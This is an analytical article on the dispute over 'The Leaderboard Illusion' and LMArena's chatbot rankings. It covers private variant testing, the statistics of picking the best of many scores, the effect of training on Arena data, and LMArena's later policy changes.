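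"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images, making 43 in total. The researchers could not identify 14 further models.

A chatbot's replies about its own identity are not very reliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental models, for example, replied that they were ChatGPT. Most of the Meta variants named Meta in many replies, but a few attributions rest on only one or two. LMArena did not dispute the count in its response.

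Most of the Meta variants answered the identity question in a short sentence, but one, code-named "spider", wrote several paragraphs about its name and its makers, including the phrases "A refreshingly direct question!" and "No fluff". This sounds a lot like the experimental Maverick, though Singh and colleagues don't say which of the 27 variants, if any, became that entry. Their NeurIPS abstract no longer names Meta and refers to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before it took second place.

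### Did only some companies know?

Singh and colleagues say that LMArena had an "unstated policy" of letting favoured companies test many variants and publish one. They found no private models from academic labs and concluded that LMArena had told only certain developers about the option.

LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity to test. It said large companies submitted more models because they built more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

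LMArena's written policy allowed private testing, so the practice was not secret. But LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version didn't make this clear. The Cohere figure shows that a company could get many tests once it knew to ask, but not that Cohere knew before November 2024. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before it submitted variants for their study.

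The absence of academic labs is weak evidence of favouritism, since a university group has fewer versions to compare and less reason to hide them. Smaller companies such as Reka and StepFun each had a private model on the site. Nobody has produced a case where LMArena refused a developer that asked.

### Why the best of many scores higher

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some of it is luck. A single model's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but a developer that enters many models and keeps the highest score will tend to keep one that was lucky.

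Suppose a variant has a 90% chance of scoring below some mark. The chance that 27 independent variants all score below it is 0.9 to the power of 27, or about 6%, so at least one will reach the mark about 94% of the time, even if all 27 are the same model. Singh and colleagues prove more generally that whenever scores vary at all, the expected maximum of two or more is higher than the expected score of one. The Bradley–Terry model does not account for this selection.

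Variants usually also differ in how much voters like them. In an appendix to the May version, Singh and colleagues write a variant's measured score as

measured score = average of the family + real difference + luck

Luck affects a score less as votes accumulate. For battles between equally strong models, the standard error (the typical size of the error in a score) is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

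### How many points is it worth?

The most criticized estimate in "The Leaderboard Illusion" came from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew the scores of imaginary variants from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. The May version's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the appendix gives about 50 from twenty.

These two figures can't describe the same simulation, because more variants should add more points. The first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. The NeurIPS abstract doesn't quantify the gain, and the 100-point figure is best disregarded.

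LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the result was not evidence about its site. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it described its own simulation, which started from real LMArena data and entered the same model many times. The best of 50 identical entries gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each.

Singh and colleagues' formula for identical variants gives about 18 points in the same situation, but it is an approximation that overestimates for numbers like these. An exact calculation gives 14. So the two sides nearly agree on the effect of luck, and their dispute is over whether to count the real differences between variants.

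The new calculation in the table below separates the two, assuming 3,000 votes per variant. The third column also assumes that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. That figure is an example from the appendix, and nobody has measured the actual spread for Meta's variants.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true scores vary | Part of the latter due to luck |
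|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

The best of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the middle. If the scores of 27 variants differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the expected gain from picking the best is 2.0 × 6.3, or about 13 points. If their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, and the gain is about 42 points. Luck makes up about 9% of the combined variance (40 of 440), so it accounts for about 4 of the 42 points.

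New votes shrink only the part of the winner's lead that came from luck. If the winner had 3,000 votes from private testing and collects another 3,000 after release, it keeps about half of its lucky gain. After 27,000 new votes, it keeps about a tenth. The other 38 points remain because voters prefer that variant to the average one.

Singh and colleagues therefore write that "Selection bias does not vanish". LMArena had already answered in its technical note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" I think LMArena is right about the statistics. If voters prefer a model by 38 points, a score that shows that lead is correct, and calling it "bias" is misleading.

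But the comparison between companies can still be unfair. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer tested several variants and picked the best. Voters really do prefer the winning variant, but its rank is weaker evidence of which developer makes better models. And if the variants differ mainly in style, the developer mostly learns which style voters like.

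### What happened when Cohere tried it

Singh and colleagues also tested the practice on LMArena. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena complained that "The Leaderboard Illusion" left out the error ranges, which LMArena had provided. It put the scores at 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20, so the ranges overlap heavily. If they are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. Chance alone could produce this result, which supports both LMArena's point that the scores were consistent and the point that a developer can benefit from a second try.

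Choosing the better of two copies gains only half the gap between their scores on average, or 8.5 points here, because a developer that enters one copy is equally likely to get either score.

The second pair was two versions of Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere considered serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the errors were about as large as for the first pair, luck alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. One pair is too few to establish how much variants usually differ, but a standard deviation of 20 looks reasonable given this gap.

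Even a few points can matter to a company that wants to advertise its rank. At the 2026 ICLR conference, Huang, Shen and colleagues reported that removing 0.003% of the battles could change which model ranked first. Willison wrote that billions of dollars of investment now depended on these scores.

### What this means for the experimental Maverick

Luck explains very little of the 144-point gap between the two Mavericks. If Meta had tested 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, choosing the one with the highest score would have added about 13 points. Under LMArena's old practice of announcing a score after 2,000 votes, the gain could have been about 16 points, and the score would have had little time to settle before launch day.

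Choosing among variants that really differed could explain more. If their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would be 42 points above the average variant. A lead of 144 points would require a standard deviation of about 72. That isn't impossible if Meta was trying very different styles, but then most of the gain would come from the tuning that made the variants different, and testing would only have let Meta identify the one voters liked.

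Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows what happened, because the private scores of Meta's variants have never been published. It isn't even clear whether the released Maverick was one of those variants.

LMArena's best argument for private testing is that it helps companies find their best model, but that argument also fails here because Meta didn't release the version that voters liked.

### Does LMArena's data help a company win?

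Private testing gives a developer prompts as well as scores. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt LMArena sends it, and LMArena also shares conversations from private tests to help developers improve their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

These prompts are useful partly because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

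To see how much LMArena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model by the same amount, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from LMArena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no LMArena data to 42.7% at the 30% share and 49.9% at the 70% share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the LMArena data did not make the model more knowledgeable.

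The jump from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the study's abstract. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so it doesn't show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and LMArena's rankings, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still overstate the effect of a particular kind of training. Taken literally, the gain would equal about 200 Arena points, which is hard to believe. Some of the gain may come from training on ordinary chat of any kind, since the comparison data included a lot of mathematics, code and other specialised tasks.

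The experiment shows that training on LMArena data can make a model do better on LMArena-like prompts without making it better at everything. It doesn't show that Meta or anyone else used the data in this way. LMArena already filtered out some repeated prompts, and in July 2025 it strengthened this filter, which then removed about 10% of votes. This should make preparing for the most common prompts less useful.

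### Unequal battles and quiet removals

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all LMArena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena objected to an earlier claim that open models accounted for only 8.8%, and put the figure at 40.9%. The two figures differed mostly because the lower one left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences are restrictive. Adding the revised study's figures for open-weight and fully open models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

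On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, about ten times the highest rate for any model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab. These are peaks from small samples. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 of 100 battles collected the day after GPT-4.5 came out. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, but this also gives the leading companies more data.

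LMArena had also stopped showing many models without announcing it. Its code listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost no battles in March and April 2025. Those 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Removing a model can make its score outdated. If people start asking more programming questions, the score of a removed model that is good at programming can't rise, and the models it was compared with keep results from the old mix of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and removed one halfway through, which changed the final order. They chose the win rates to make the problem visible, so the simulation shows that removing a model can change the rankings, but not how large the effect is on LMArena.

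After LMArena's reply, Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented four findings in their NeurIPS slides: private testing, unequal access to data, the risk of overfitting and the silent removal of models.

### What LMArena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena has adopted one and part of another, judging by the policy that Arena last updated on 30 April 2026:

| Recommendation | Position under the April 2026 policy |
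|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: private results go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Not adopted: all developers may test several, subject to capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: LMArena decides which models to retire |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly adopted: usually equal chances for public models, but more battles for new and leading ones |
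| List all removed models | Adopted: a public list of models retired from battles |

Arena's changelog records two further changes that LMArena made to the scores. One, in effect since 23 July 2025, gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that a popular model's extra battles don't dominate the calculation. This makes the scores fairer but widens their error ranges, and it doesn't change who receives the data.

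On 18 September 2025, LMArena began marking scores as preliminary when they rest on votes from private testing. This rule is broader than its original proposal, which applied only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. LMArena had also proposed to keep the label until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but the policy now requires only "enough".

The label is a reasonable answer to the problem of luck, but calculating the score from fresh votes alone would be more thorough. LMArena showed it could do this in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog doesn't give a reason.

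Neither method affects the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. Limiting the number of variants would reduce that advantage. In the example above, cutting the number from 27 to 3 lowers the expected gain from 42 points to 18. The limit would have to cover a whole launch, because a developer limited to three at a time could test 27 in nine rounds.

If LMArena published every score, a company could still choose its best version, but readers would see how many versions it had tested and how the others had done. Developers might stop bringing unfinished models to LMArena, though, if every failure became public. Publishing only the number of variants would mostly avoid that problem. LMArena doesn't require even this, so a reader who sees a preliminary score can't tell how many versions the developer tested.
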